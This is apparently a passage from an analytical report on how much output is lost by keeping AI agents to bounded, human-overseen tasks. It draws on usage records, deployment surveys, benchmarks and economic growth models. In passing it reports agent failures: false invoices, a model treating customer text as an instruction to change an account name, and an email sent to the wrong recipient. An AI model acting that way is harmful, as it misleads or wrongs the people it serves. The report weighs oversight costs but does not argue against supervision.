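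Choosing a good problem is part of the hardest intellectual work, and the Navier–Stokes run didn't test whether AI systems can do it. There is little other evidence, and most of it suggests they do it poorly. Nachkov and colleagues' agent chose calculators, and models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. For now, leaving the choice of problem to people probably loses little capability, whereas dictating the steps could make a result like the Navier–Stokes one impossible. Leaving the choice to people would lose more if models became better than experts at choosing questions.

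### The missing comparison

A single trial can prove that something is possible, as the Navier–Stokes run did, or reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for, such as the false invoices. But none of the trials above included a bounded version for comparison, so they can't measure how much capability is lost when AI systems are kept to bounded tasks.

Vending-Bench could be extended inexpensively to compare open-ended and bounded agents. In some simulated years, an agent would run the vending machine however it chose. In others, the same model would work inside a fixed daily workflow, where a program checks the stock and decides when to reorder, and the model only sets prices and writes to suppliers. A third group of agents would choose their own steps but need a person's approval for large orders and new suppliers. All three groups would need equal budgets, including human time, and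 equally careful tuning.

The number of runs matters because results vary widely. If the published margin of $1,074 for GPT-6 Astra is a standard error over five runs, single runs typically differ from the average by about $2,400. Researchers would then need about 40 runs of each of two arrangements to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $1,500 between them. If GPT-6 Sol's results vary as much as Astra's, the 80 runs needed to make this comparison with Sol would cost about $8,300 in model fees.

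Such a simulation would still leave out work that nobody thought to specify, because its designers decide what can happen in it. To include that work, researchers could use real shops, randomly assigned to three groups. In the first group, the agent would decide what needed doing. In the second, a manager would set the agent's tasks each week. The manager would also bring local knowledge, and a benefit from that knowledge could be mistaken for a benefit from limiting the agent to set tasks. To separate the two, agents in the third group would choose their own tasks but could ask the manager questions.

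The trials would have to last for months. If Project Vend is a guide, set procedures would work well at first, because they prevent familiar mistakes. The free agents should do comparatively better later, as suppliers close and customers ask for things the manager hadn't planned for.

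## Usage records and surveys from deployed systems

Companies that offer both an assistant and an agent have records of the same people using each, so they can compare the two, which the open-ended trials did not do. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses records from Perplexity, an AI search company. Its assistant, Search, finds and summarises information. Its agent, Computer, can also do the work that comes next, such as writing a program or preparing training materials.

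### The same request to an assistant and an agent

Yang and colleagues looked for pairs of sessions in which one user had sent nearly identical opening requests to both products. Comparing all the sessions on each product would be misleading because people tend to save their harder jobs for an agent. The sample was 10,000 pairs from 8,357 people, collected between February and May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*, a critical trade-press article.

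| | Search (assistant) | Computer (agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine work per session | 33 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Estimated time to finish the task, including the person's work | 269 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Requests followed by a dissatisfied message | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Sessions in which the system paused to consult the user | 0.8% | 38% |
| Sessions that the user interrupted | 3.4% | 3.7% |

Yang and colleagues valued people's time at US wages for each kind of work and estimated that the cost per task fell by 94%. In programming, the estimated time fell from 596 minutes to 48.

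This comparison concerns a limit on acting. Search leaves every step outside research to the user, while Computer chooses and carries out the steps. The user set the goal in both cases, and Computer often stopped to ask for approval or clarification. The figures therefore concern the value of letting AI act within a task that somebody has set, and don't cover letting it choose its own goals. They also aren't strictly a capability penalty, because the products differ in price and tools, and Computer used 48 times as much machine time.

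The researchers took the actions that Computer had performed, excluded the searches that the assistant could also have done, and estimated how long an experienced person would need for each remaining action, without timing anyone doing the tasks. These estimates account for nearly all of the 269 minutes. The agent's 36 minutes are 26 minutes of its own work plus an assumed ten minutes of human oversight.

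### The task length at which the agent becomes cheaper

Yang's own summary of *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* explains the savings with a simple cost model. Every task has a fixed cost, F, which doesn't depend on its length, and a cost per step, c. With an agent the fixed cost is higher, because the user has to specify the whole job and check the whole result. The cost per step is lower, because the machine does what the person would otherwise do by hand. For a task of n steps:

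cost = F + c × n

The agent is cheaper when

n > (F of agent − F of assistant) ÷ (c of assistant − c of agent)

The published averages are enough to fill this in roughly. Let L be the number of minutes the manual steps would take, and count all costs in minutes of the worker's wages. With the assistant, the job costs about L. With the agent, a 94% saving on 269 minutes leaves a cost of about 16 minutes. Ten of those are oversight, so computing costs the equivalent of about six minutes, or 0.02 for each minute of manual work. The agent is then cheaper when

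L > 10 ÷ (1 − 0.02) ≈ 10 minutes

Yang puts the threshold somewhat higher. A person using Search would have to finish all the manual steps in under 20 minutes to match the agent's cost. This is probably because Yang keeps the agent's computing cost at its average, while the calculation above lowers it for shorter tasks. If the agent takes its average 26 minutes and needs another ten of oversight, it is faster only for tasks that would take more than 36 minutes by hand. A 25-minute task could therefore be cheaper with the agent but take longer.

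An agent saves money on jobs that take longer to do than to specify and check, so the minimum job length worth delegating is almost the same as the oversight time. A person who needs an hour to check a contract gains nothing from having an agent draft it if typing it themselves would take 50 minutes.

Failures raise the threshold too. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had models do customer-support work in a simulated online shop for computer parts. In December 2025 the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of 150 tasks. If a person has to redo each failed job, the 40% is also subtracted in the denominator, and the threshold becomes 10 ÷ (1 − 0.02 − 0.40), or about 17 minutes.

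| Human oversight per task | Threshold if the agent always succeeds | Threshold if it fails 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 31 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 61 minutes | 103 minutes |

In the model, the agent's advantage keeps growing with task length, without limit. *On economics of A S I agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this, arguing that human costs rise in proportion to task length while an agent's costs rise faster because errors accumulate. On that view, human checking is the main expense in complex work, and cheaper computing can't remove that barrier.

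A rough calculation supports the objection. Suppose that checking a long job takes a tenth as long as doing it. Including computing, an attempt by the agent then costs about 12% as much as doing the job manually, so trying the agent first saves money only if its chance of success is above 12%. Suppose also that this chance is 50% for jobs as long as the model's time horizon and halves with each additional horizon of length. It is then 12.5% at three horizons, so an agent with a five-hour horizon would be worth trying on jobs of up to about 15 hours. Free computing would raise that limit only to about 17 hours, while doubling the horizon would raise it to 30. This assumes that the checker notices every failure and that failed attempts do no damage.

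The Search assistant keeps its advantage on short tasks. After adopting the Computer agent, users sent more requests per day to Search than similar people who hadn't adopted the agent. Yang suggests that Computer freed time for more small jobs.

### How far to trust the savings

Matching requests from the same person removes many differences between users, but it doesn't show why someone sent the same request twice. Some may have turned to Computer because Search had disappointed them, and in those cases the assistant was unusually weak at the task. Others may have wanted a quick answer from Search and a finished product from Computer, though they typed the same words. The 269-minute figure is based on the assumption that the Search user would have gone on to do everything the agent did.

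That assumption matters because the human time is estimated from the agent's own actions, so an unnecessary chart adds to the estimated manual labour and makes the agent appear to save more. Yang and colleagues checked the result by having a language model estimate the human time from the text of the request. This gave similar savings, but it also assumes that a person does every remaining step by hand. In 25 interviews, users reported working anywhere from 5 to 300 times faster, a range too wide to confirm much. The size of the gap is more reassuring, because the estimated manual times would have to be 16 times too long for the average cost advantage to disappear.

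The researchers inferred quality from the user's next message, and counted complaints, corrections and repeated requests as dissatisfaction. As PPC Land points out, a user who accepts a polished but faulty result counts as satisfied. That error probably favours the agent, whose output is longer and harder to check. The method could also favour Search, since a user who gave up on it and took the request to Computer would have left no complaint. The 55% reduction amounts to 16 fewer dissatisfied messages per thousand requests.

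Three of the four researchers worked for Perplexity, and the fourth, Yang, is at Harvard. Perplexity supplied the data, and the result favours its newer, paid product over its older, free one. The comparison includes no competitor's product. The users were mostly enthusiasts, since the records begin two days after Computer's release.

Independent evidence supports the speed gains more strongly than the savings. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compared 48 human workers with four agent systems on 16 tasks. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. They cost $0.94 a task with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with about $25 for a person. Those prices exclude checking the agents' work, which had significant quality gaps. PPC Land reports that, in the same study, people who used AI to automate their work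 could end up 17.7% slower once verification time was counted. In those cases, oversight, which Yang's model assumes takes a fixed ten minutes, uses up all the time saved.

### Work that people gave only to the agent

Savings on matched tasks leave out requests that nobody would have sent to an assistant. Yang and colleagues looked for such requests by having a language model classify 5,000 requests to each product from the same 5,000 people. Of the requests to Computer, 23% included a work activity that never appeared in Search. With a looser rule, which presumably also counts activities that were very rare in Search, the share was 41%. These requests tended to need more complex reasoning and knowledge from more fields.

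People also used the agent for a wider range of tasks. In a separate sample, 59% of requests to Computer fell outside the user's main occupation, compared with 50% for Search. The average request drew on 2.40 fields of knowledge for Computer and 1.74 for Search.

The 23% resembles the 20 unspecified tasks in the invented example at the start, which the free agent could attempt and the bounded system couldn't. It is probably an upper estimate of what an assistant's users have to go without, because a request may include one new activity and five familiar ones. An activity missing from 5,000 requests may also occur in a larger sample, and a user who never asked Search to lay out a brochure may have been doing it for years in other software. But the figure does include work that a test built from matched tasks can't measure.

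Other sources from 2026 also describe programmers using AI for a wider range of work. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) asked developers what AI had enabled them to do. Of the responses, 45% described doing familiar work faster, 36.9% described work that had been beyond their skills or not worth the effort, and 12.4% described new duties such as directing agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), based on records from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reports that as adoption deepens, users delegate a wider range of work, including debugging, documentation and running systems.

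In all three sources, a person still decided what the agent should do. People could take on a wider range of work because an agent could carry it out, so a company could keep each of these tasks bounded and lose little of that added range. It would lose much more by allowing its staff only an assistant rather than an agent.

### How much freedom users grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of turns last less than about 45 seconds, and that figure hardly changed over several months. Between October 2025 and January 2026, however, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

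Anthropic argues that this shows a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they get. If better models had caused the increase, it should have come in jumps as each one appeared, but the rise was smooth. Growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious projects, or steady improvements to the software would explain that. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled and people returned from their holidays to more tightly defined work. The measure therefore reflects who is using the agent as much as how far they trust it.

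More experienced users also tend to supervise the agent less closely. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. However, the data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. These unusually heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Some of the change may also reflect users finding the setting, since auto mode was not yet the default.

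Users who approved fewer individual steps interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people who had used the program around ten times. They seem to have replaced approval of each step with general supervision. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

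The model initiates some of the stops. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to request approval in only 11%. Removing every permission prompt would therefore leave most of these pauses in place. Many of them probably improve the result, as the questions did in *Ambig-SWE*.

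Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 73% of the actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Both figures are upper estimates, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

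### Time horizons and working time

METR's time horizons seem to show a much larger gap between ability and use. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in January, and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By November the horizon had reached about a working week for recent models including GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites an account in The Information of Kinniment and colleagues' update. Faisal adds that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In January Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026 and thought 40 hours was the upper end of what was likely.

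Estimates of the long horizons are imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), is that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The horizons also describe tasks that a computer can mostly score. Newsroom America reports that in the November update, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

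The five-hour horizon and the 45-second figure measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show that people use only a four-hundredth of what the model can do. The horizon is based on how long a skilled person would need for a task, while Anthropic's logs record how long the agent actually ran. METR's agents also work without interruption in a setting where mistakes have no consequences. At the 50% horizon they fail half the time, and few people would hand over a five-hour job on those terms.

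Roughly converting machine time into human time makes the measures comparable. In the matched Perplexity sessions, 26 minutes of machine work replaced an estimated 268 minutes of human work, a ratio of about ten to one. If the same ratio held for Claude Code, a 45-minute turn would correspond to seven and a half hours of human work. That is longer than Opus 4.5's horizon, so the most ambitious users were already near or beyond the limit of what the model could reliably do. Even if the ratio were five to one, they would have been using most of the horizon.

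The median turn of 45 seconds converts to about seven and a half minutes of human work. Much of the gap between that and five hours must come from small requests, such as renaming a variable, where a short turn involves no restraint. People also used Claude Code regularly, averaging 20 hours a week in a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions.

AI systems still have some unused ability on tasks of ordinary length. Fithian found that half-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones, so a user who now hands over seven-minute tasks could probably hand over half-hour tasks with little extra risk of failure, and would have to step in a quarter as often. Anthropic's staff moved in this direction between August and December 2025, when their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session and the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The models also improved over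 those months, so the figures can't separate the effect of greater trust from the effect of better models.

### Why deployed agents stop after a few steps

Claude Code's users are mostly programmers who can freely change its settings. Companies that build agents for staff or customers set the limits in advance, and have made them much stricter. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They concentrated on 86 systems already in use or in a pilot.

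Of these systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% for fewer than five. Only 60 respondents answered that question, so the margin of error on the 68% is about 12 points either way. Many of the respondents came through AI events and the researchers' professional networks. But the interviews are consistent with the survey. Sixteen of the 20 teams used workflows whose sequence was set in advance. One system, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each part but can't change the order. Only one team allowed unrestricted exploration, and it did so inside a sandbox with automatic tests on all output.

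The interviews contain some evidence that little capability is lost under such limits. Fifteen of the 20 systems could work in the background, where waiting for a person does little harm, and teams whose agents took minutes said this was still about ten times faster than people. Among survey respondents who had considered alternatives, 83% preferred their agent to ordinary software or human work. But these comparisons are with people and older software, while the loss depends on what a freer agent would have achieved. Few teams could know that, since 15 of the 20 had no benchmark of their own.

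Builders mostly gave unreliability as the reason for the limits. When they ranked their priorities, 38% put core technical performance, which includes reliability, first, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations knowingly gave up capability in exchange for control. Ritchie and colleagues agree that the limits reflected real weaknesses in the models, and their tests include examples. When a customer who wanted a refund mentioned that the package had arrived, GPT-5 didn't recognise the request as a return. Another customer wrote that the name on the account "should be set to Sarah Kim", and GPT-5 treated this as an instruction to change it. A person who checks the result after five steps can catch such a mistake before the refund goes wrong.

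Both explanations can be true for 2025. If an agent usually goes wrong by its thirtieth step, stopping it at the tenth loses little capability because the agent is unreliable. The explanations lead to different predictions once models improve. If teams set the limits because models were unreliable, teams whose models make a tenth as many errors should let them run about ten times as long, since the chance of a run without errors would stay about the same. If the work has few steps, or the steps are well known, the limits should stay where they are.

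Models have improved by more than that on at least one test of office work. According to *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), the best agent completed 43% of 690 tasks in 2024, and Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% in 2026, at about 36 cents per task. The failure rate fell by a factor of about 25. Fable 5 still did something harmful, such as sending an email to the wrong person, in 1.9% of tasks. At that rate, an agent that handles a thousand customer requests a day would make 19 such mistakes, which could justify checking its outgoing messages even if its other steps didn't need checking.

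Limits on AI systems have loosened since 2025, most clearly in programming, as the switch to auto mode shows. Code is also unusually easy to check because developers can run and test it. This suggests that the limits depend on how quickly someone can discover an error as well as on how often errors happen. Several of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had no quick way to discover errors. Those building insurance agents learned of a mistake only when a claim lost money or a patient's approval was late, and a better model would not have shortened that delay.

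## Economic models of assistive and autonomous AI

Usage records can show how much time an agent saves on one request, as the Perplexity comparison did, but not what a whole economy would lose by forgoing those savings. If everyone works faster, wages and prices change, people move to other jobs, and quicker research eventually helps every industry. Economists use growth models to estimate these wider effects. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses one to compare two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI systems work alone, at least as well as people do, and firms can add more of them by buying more computers.

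### Tool World and Agent World

Both economies produce output Y from capital K (machines and buildings), technology A, and labour:

Tool World: Y = Kᵅ(AL)¹⁻ᵅ

Agent World: Y = Kᵅ[A(L + ωN)]¹⁻ᵅ

L is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, with ω between 1 and 10. The exponent α is 0.35, capital's usual share of income.

Technology improves through research. Its growth depends on the research workforce R, and the same growth takes more researchers as knowledge accumulates. The two worlds differ here too:

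Tool World: R = (1 + ψ) × human researchers

Agent World: R = human researchers + θ × AI researchers

An assistant makes a human researcher 10 to 90% more productive (ψ), while an AI researcher does the work of 1 to 20 people (θ).

The number of agents depends on how much computing equipment the economy owns. Sytsma assumes that society spends between 0.3% and 10% of output on this equipment, and that the price falls by 15% a year. From some date between 2026 and 2030, agents can also replicate themselves, so the same equipment supports more of them as computing gets cheaper. Agent World therefore has a feedback loop in which output pays for computers, the computers run agents, and the agents produce more output and ideas. Tool World has no such loop, and its workforce grows only with the population, by 0.7% a year at first and 0.5% by 2045.

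Nobody knows the right values for most of the AI quantities, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average output in 2045 (Tool World = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.97 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

Agent World's economy grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average (2.6 points at the median) and ends up about 3.6 times as large.

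### Why the average is so high

The growth rates and the final ratio don't seem to match. Over 20 years, an economy growing by 5.8% a year becomes 3.09 times as large, and one growing by 2.0% becomes 1.49 times as large. That makes the first about 2.1 times the size of the second, not 3.6. At the median growth rate of 4.6%, the ratio is only about 1.7. A ratio of 3.55 would require a steady lead of 6.7 percentage points a year.

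This happens because compounding gives extreme simulations much more weight in the average of final sizes than in the average of growth rates. Suppose Agent World's growth lead is 2.6 points in nine simulations and 14.6 points in a tenth. The average lead is 3.8 points and the median is 2.6, as in the RAND results. Agent World ends up about 1.7 times as large as Tool World in the nine ordinary simulations but 14.5 times as large in the tenth, which raises the average ratio to 2.9. In some of RAND's simulations, Agent World ended up several orders of magnitude larger. If one run in a thousand has a ratio of 1,000, it adds 1.0 to the average.

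The ratio of 1.7 is therefore a better guide to a typical simulation, but this median is not a forecast, because it depends on the ranges Sytsma chose. The number of agents that a unit of computing equipment can support mattered most. Its range spans a factor of a thousand, and Sytsma labels it "highly speculative".

Tool World grew faster than Agent World in about 2% of simulations, but only by about 0.1 percentage points a year. In these runs, agents were few and inefficient. The research equation for Agent World doesn't include any help from AI tools for human researchers, so an Agent World with very few agents does less research than Tool World. A real economy with agents could use AI tools as well, so these cases probably reflect the equations more than any advantage of tools.

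### What the assumptions decide

Sytsma calls Agent World's lead unsurprising because the model is defined so that human population growth limits Tool World but not Agent World. The simulations estimate the size of the lead but can't test whether that limit is real.

The model also understates how much tools could add to growth in Tool World. AI tools appear only in its research equation, so an assistant that helps an accountant finish in half the time adds nothing to output. The boost to researchers stays constant from 2025 to 2045, which leaves out any improvement in the tools. If tools also made every worker 25% more productive by 2045, and investment kept pace, Tool World would grow about 1.1 percentage points a year faster. That could remove up to two fifths of the median gap, though somewhat less if people in Agent World used the same tools.

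Other assumptions favour Agent World. Its agents are safe and do what people want, displaced workers find new roles without a crisis, and an agent can replace a person in any job. Sytsma accepts that growth would be significantly lower if people and agents needed each other's work, and calls the results an upper bound on the economic gains.

Agent World's simulated lead is not a strict upper bound, because agents that need less computing than the simulations assume would be more numerous and the lead would be larger. Sytsma estimates that an agent with the computing power of a human brain would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ calculations for a day's work, or about a quarter of a petaFLOP-day, the report's unit of computing. The simulations assume between 100 and 100,000 petaFLOP-days per agent, so even the lowest value is about 400 times the brain-based estimate.

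Sytsma also reports a threshold in AI's share of the research workforce. Agent World's lead is small when that share is below a quarter, but exceeds 25 points a year by 2045 when it is 90% or more. The threshold arises partly from measuring AI research as a share. If the number of human researchers stays the same, raising AI's share from 10% to 50% nearly doubles the total workforce, while raising it from 50% to 90% multiplies the total by five. A threshold in the share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that adding a few AI researchers has no benefit.

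Sytsma calculated that Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times one year's GDP to make up for its lower output until 2045. The lower figure is for a very risk-averse planner, who gives little weight to the few simulations with enormous growth. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP. The comparison assumes that Agent World is safe, so any real chance of disaster there would favor Tool World.

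Neither Tool World nor Agent World includes bounded tasks, which is the main difficulty in applying the estimate to them. An agent that repairs a specified bug and stops does work that Tool World rules out, but it still needs a person to specify the bug and perhaps check the repair, which Agent World doesn't require. The 3.8 points estimate the value of letting AI replace human labour altogether. The capability lost by keeping AI to bounded tasks would be some part of that.

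### Who gains when AI may only advise

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, study a similar restriction inside firms. In their model, each job brings a problem of random difficulty between 0 and 1. A person with knowledge z solves every problem easier than z, and so completes a share z of jobs alone. Someone who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable "solver", and each question takes up a fraction h of the solver's time. One solver can therefore support

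n = 1 ÷ [h × (1 − z)]

workers. If h is one half and the workers solve 60% of problems themselves, that is five workers.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, an autonomous AI can do jobs itself or answer questions, while a non-autonomous AI is an assistant that can only answer questions. Computing power is plentiful, so there are more AI agents than people can work with. The spare agents do jobs on their own if they are autonomous and sit idle if they are not. Ide and Talamàs prove that total output is therefore always higher with autonomous AI.

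The gains go to different people in each case. The table applies their equations to an invented economy in which knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, h is one half, the AI solves 60% of problems, and there are five AI agents per person. One unit is the value of a completed job.

| | No AI | AI that only advises | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of a person who can solve nothing alone | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
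| Pay of a person who can solve 90% alone | 1.14 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| Average pay | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Output per person, including the agents' work | 0.69 | 0.74 | 3.72 |

The least knowledgeable person does best when AI only advises, because the advice is free and AI doesn't compete for jobs. The expert does best when AI is autonomous, because it then supplies cheap workers to supervise and no longer competes as an adviser. Average pay is slightly higher when AI is restricted to advising. The output lost to this restriction would have gone to the owners of the computers. *Introducing AI Agents*, Balsinde's summary of a talk by Talamàs, also makes this last point.

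The fivefold difference in output depends almost entirely on the invented number of agents. With ten agents per person, output would be about nine times as high with autonomous AI. The model assumes that there is always another job worth doing and that an agent working alone needs nobody to specify or check its work. It therefore clearly implies that limiting AI to assistance lowers output, but it can't be used to estimate by how much. Ide and Talamàs expect reality to lie between their two cases, since most AI systems can do some jobs alone and not others.

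### Adding up tasks

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated a far lower figure by adding up gains task by task. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work. For example, if AI cut costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.75%, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year over ten years.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give Acemoglu's estimate as under 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year over the next decade. Sytsma gives it as 0.10 to 0.16 points, probably for output growth, which also includes the effect of extra investment. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and got 0.7 points with their own. The method's result depends on how many tasks AI affects and how much it saves on each, so it isn't necessarily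 small.

Tool World's gain over an economy without AI, 0.2 points a year, is close to Acemoglu's figure. The large number in the RAND report comes from agents that can do every job and multiply, which Acemoglu's sum over a small share of tasks leaves out. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to because they concern AI with very different abilities.

### The slowest step

Jones and Tonetti explain why even spectacular progress on some tasks may add little to total output. They treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that more of one can't easily make up for a lack of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. At σ = 1 or above, unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, at which the scarcest tasks limit total output.

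Suppose machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changed. Output would then be multiplied by

[1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so automating it perfectly would raise output by less than 1%. Perfectly automating all work done at computers, about a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. These results depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ were 0.75, the same automation of computer work would more than triple output.

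Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, including the automation of research. If machines improve at their historical pace throughout the economy, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

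In this model, legally requiring people to do a task has the same effect as machines never being able to learn it. At the historical pace, keeping a small share of tasks human forever makes no visible difference for about 75 years. At the faster pace, it determines whether growth explodes within 35 years. But the tasks that stay human in these simulations are the ones machines are worst at. A rule that a person must approve every payment reserves a task that machines can already do, so the economic loss would begin immediately.

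These figures are preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, reports 13% growth in 2040 under the fastest scenario, so the number has varied between versions. The post itself forecasts at least 30% by then because it expects automation to come sooner than in Jones's scenarios. The disagreement is largely about how soon the last weak links will disappear, which can't be determined from historical data.

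### Models with a required human role

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) includes human work in its model of production, which it treats as a sequence of steps. AI can do several neighbouring steps as a chain, and a person checks only the result of the last one. For example, a data scientist might let AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft the report, and then read only the report. Adding a step to the chain requires no extra checking, but giving that step to a person breaks the chain and creates another checkpoint.

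A rule that someone must check every step therefore takes more human time, relative to checking only the final result, as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a task has ten steps, each check takes five minutes, and the AI redoes whatever fails a check. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, checking every step takes 53 minutes of human time on average, and checking only the final result takes 8. If each step succeeds 75% of the time, checking every step takes 67 minutes and checking only the final result takes 89, so the rule saves time.

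The occupational data Demirer and colleagues collected fit the model. AI does fewer of the steps suited to it in jobs where those steps are scattered than in jobs where they are grouped together. Preparing a lecture, for example, includes a long block of work that AI can do, while tutoring mixes the same kinds of work with constant attention to the student. However, the researchers used a language model to put each occupation's steps in order, and any errors in that ordering would affect the result.

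In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that, across the whole economy, cheaper computing doesn't make human checking cheaper, so the useful output of AI can grow no faster than people's capacity to verify it. That capacity may shrink, because experts learn to judge work by doing the routine jobs that firms are now automating.

This limit allows a rough estimate of how much of the RAND result bounded agents could keep. Suppose that specifying and checking a job takes a tenth as long as doing it, as in the earlier calculation for long jobs. If people did nothing else, they could oversee ten times as much work as they can do themselves. At Agent World's average growth rate, output in 2045 is only about three times its 2025 level, so a tenfold limit would hardly matter by then. It would matter a great deal in the extreme simulations, where output grows by a factor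 of hundreds or thousands. It would also keep AI's share of the research workforce to roughly 90%, about where Sytsma found the largest leads. On these assumptions, requiring human oversight would remove much of the difference between the average ratio of 3.6 and the typical one of 1.7, but little of the typical gain.

The estimate is very sensitive to checking time. If checking took half as long as doing the work, people could oversee only twice as much work as they could do themselves, and the limit could bind before 2045 even in an ordinary simulation. The estimate also assumes that anyone can check any work, which is not true in medicine or cryptography.

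Research on automating AI development uses similar limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling on research capacity when AI can do a share a of research tasks and computing power is unlimited:

ceiling = L × (1 − a)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

With a fixed number of human researchers and Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3, the ceiling on research output is 2.7 times the human-only level when AI does half the tasks, 27 times when it does 90%, and about 720 times when it does 99%. These ceilings are much higher than the weak-link results for software might suggest, because the formula lets people move to the tasks AI doesn't do. A rule that keeps 10% of research tasks human still allows a very large acceleration, but a far smaller one than a rule that keeps 1%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that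 shortages of computing power or data could hold research back. If one of them did, relaxing the human requirement would gain little.

### When small losses become large

Suppose that keeping AI to bounded tasks lowers productivity by 5% on each task it affects. If those tasks make up half the economy, total output falls by about 2.5%. If they make up all of it, output falls by 5%, with or without weak links. Lower output also reduces investment, which raises the eventual loss to about 8% with RAND's value for capital's share. These losses are roughly proportional to the loss on each task.

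The losses from keeping AI to bounded tasks grow much faster when the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb study this kind of production, in which one poor component can spoil the whole product. If a product depends on 20 tasks and the limit makes each one 5% worse, the product's value falls by 64%, but if the limit affects only one task, the value falls by 5%. However, when machines take over some of the tasks, people have more time for the rest and can do them better.

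Losses can also grow over time, but only if they slow growth itself. If a task takes 5% longer both now and in 20 years, the loss hasn't grown. Slower research could reduce growth, but even then the effect may be small. In RAND's baseline, technology improves by 0.9% a year. Doing 5% less research would slow this to about 0.86%, leaving technology less than 1% behind after 20 years.

The loss can compound when AI does the research that improves AI. If a limit cuts the annual growth of research capacity from 20% to 19%, capacity after 20 years is 15% lower than it would have been, and the gap keeps widening. This assumes that the limit slows the bottleneck in the research, which it would not do where researchers mostly wait for trials that take months.

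## Whether competition wears the limits away

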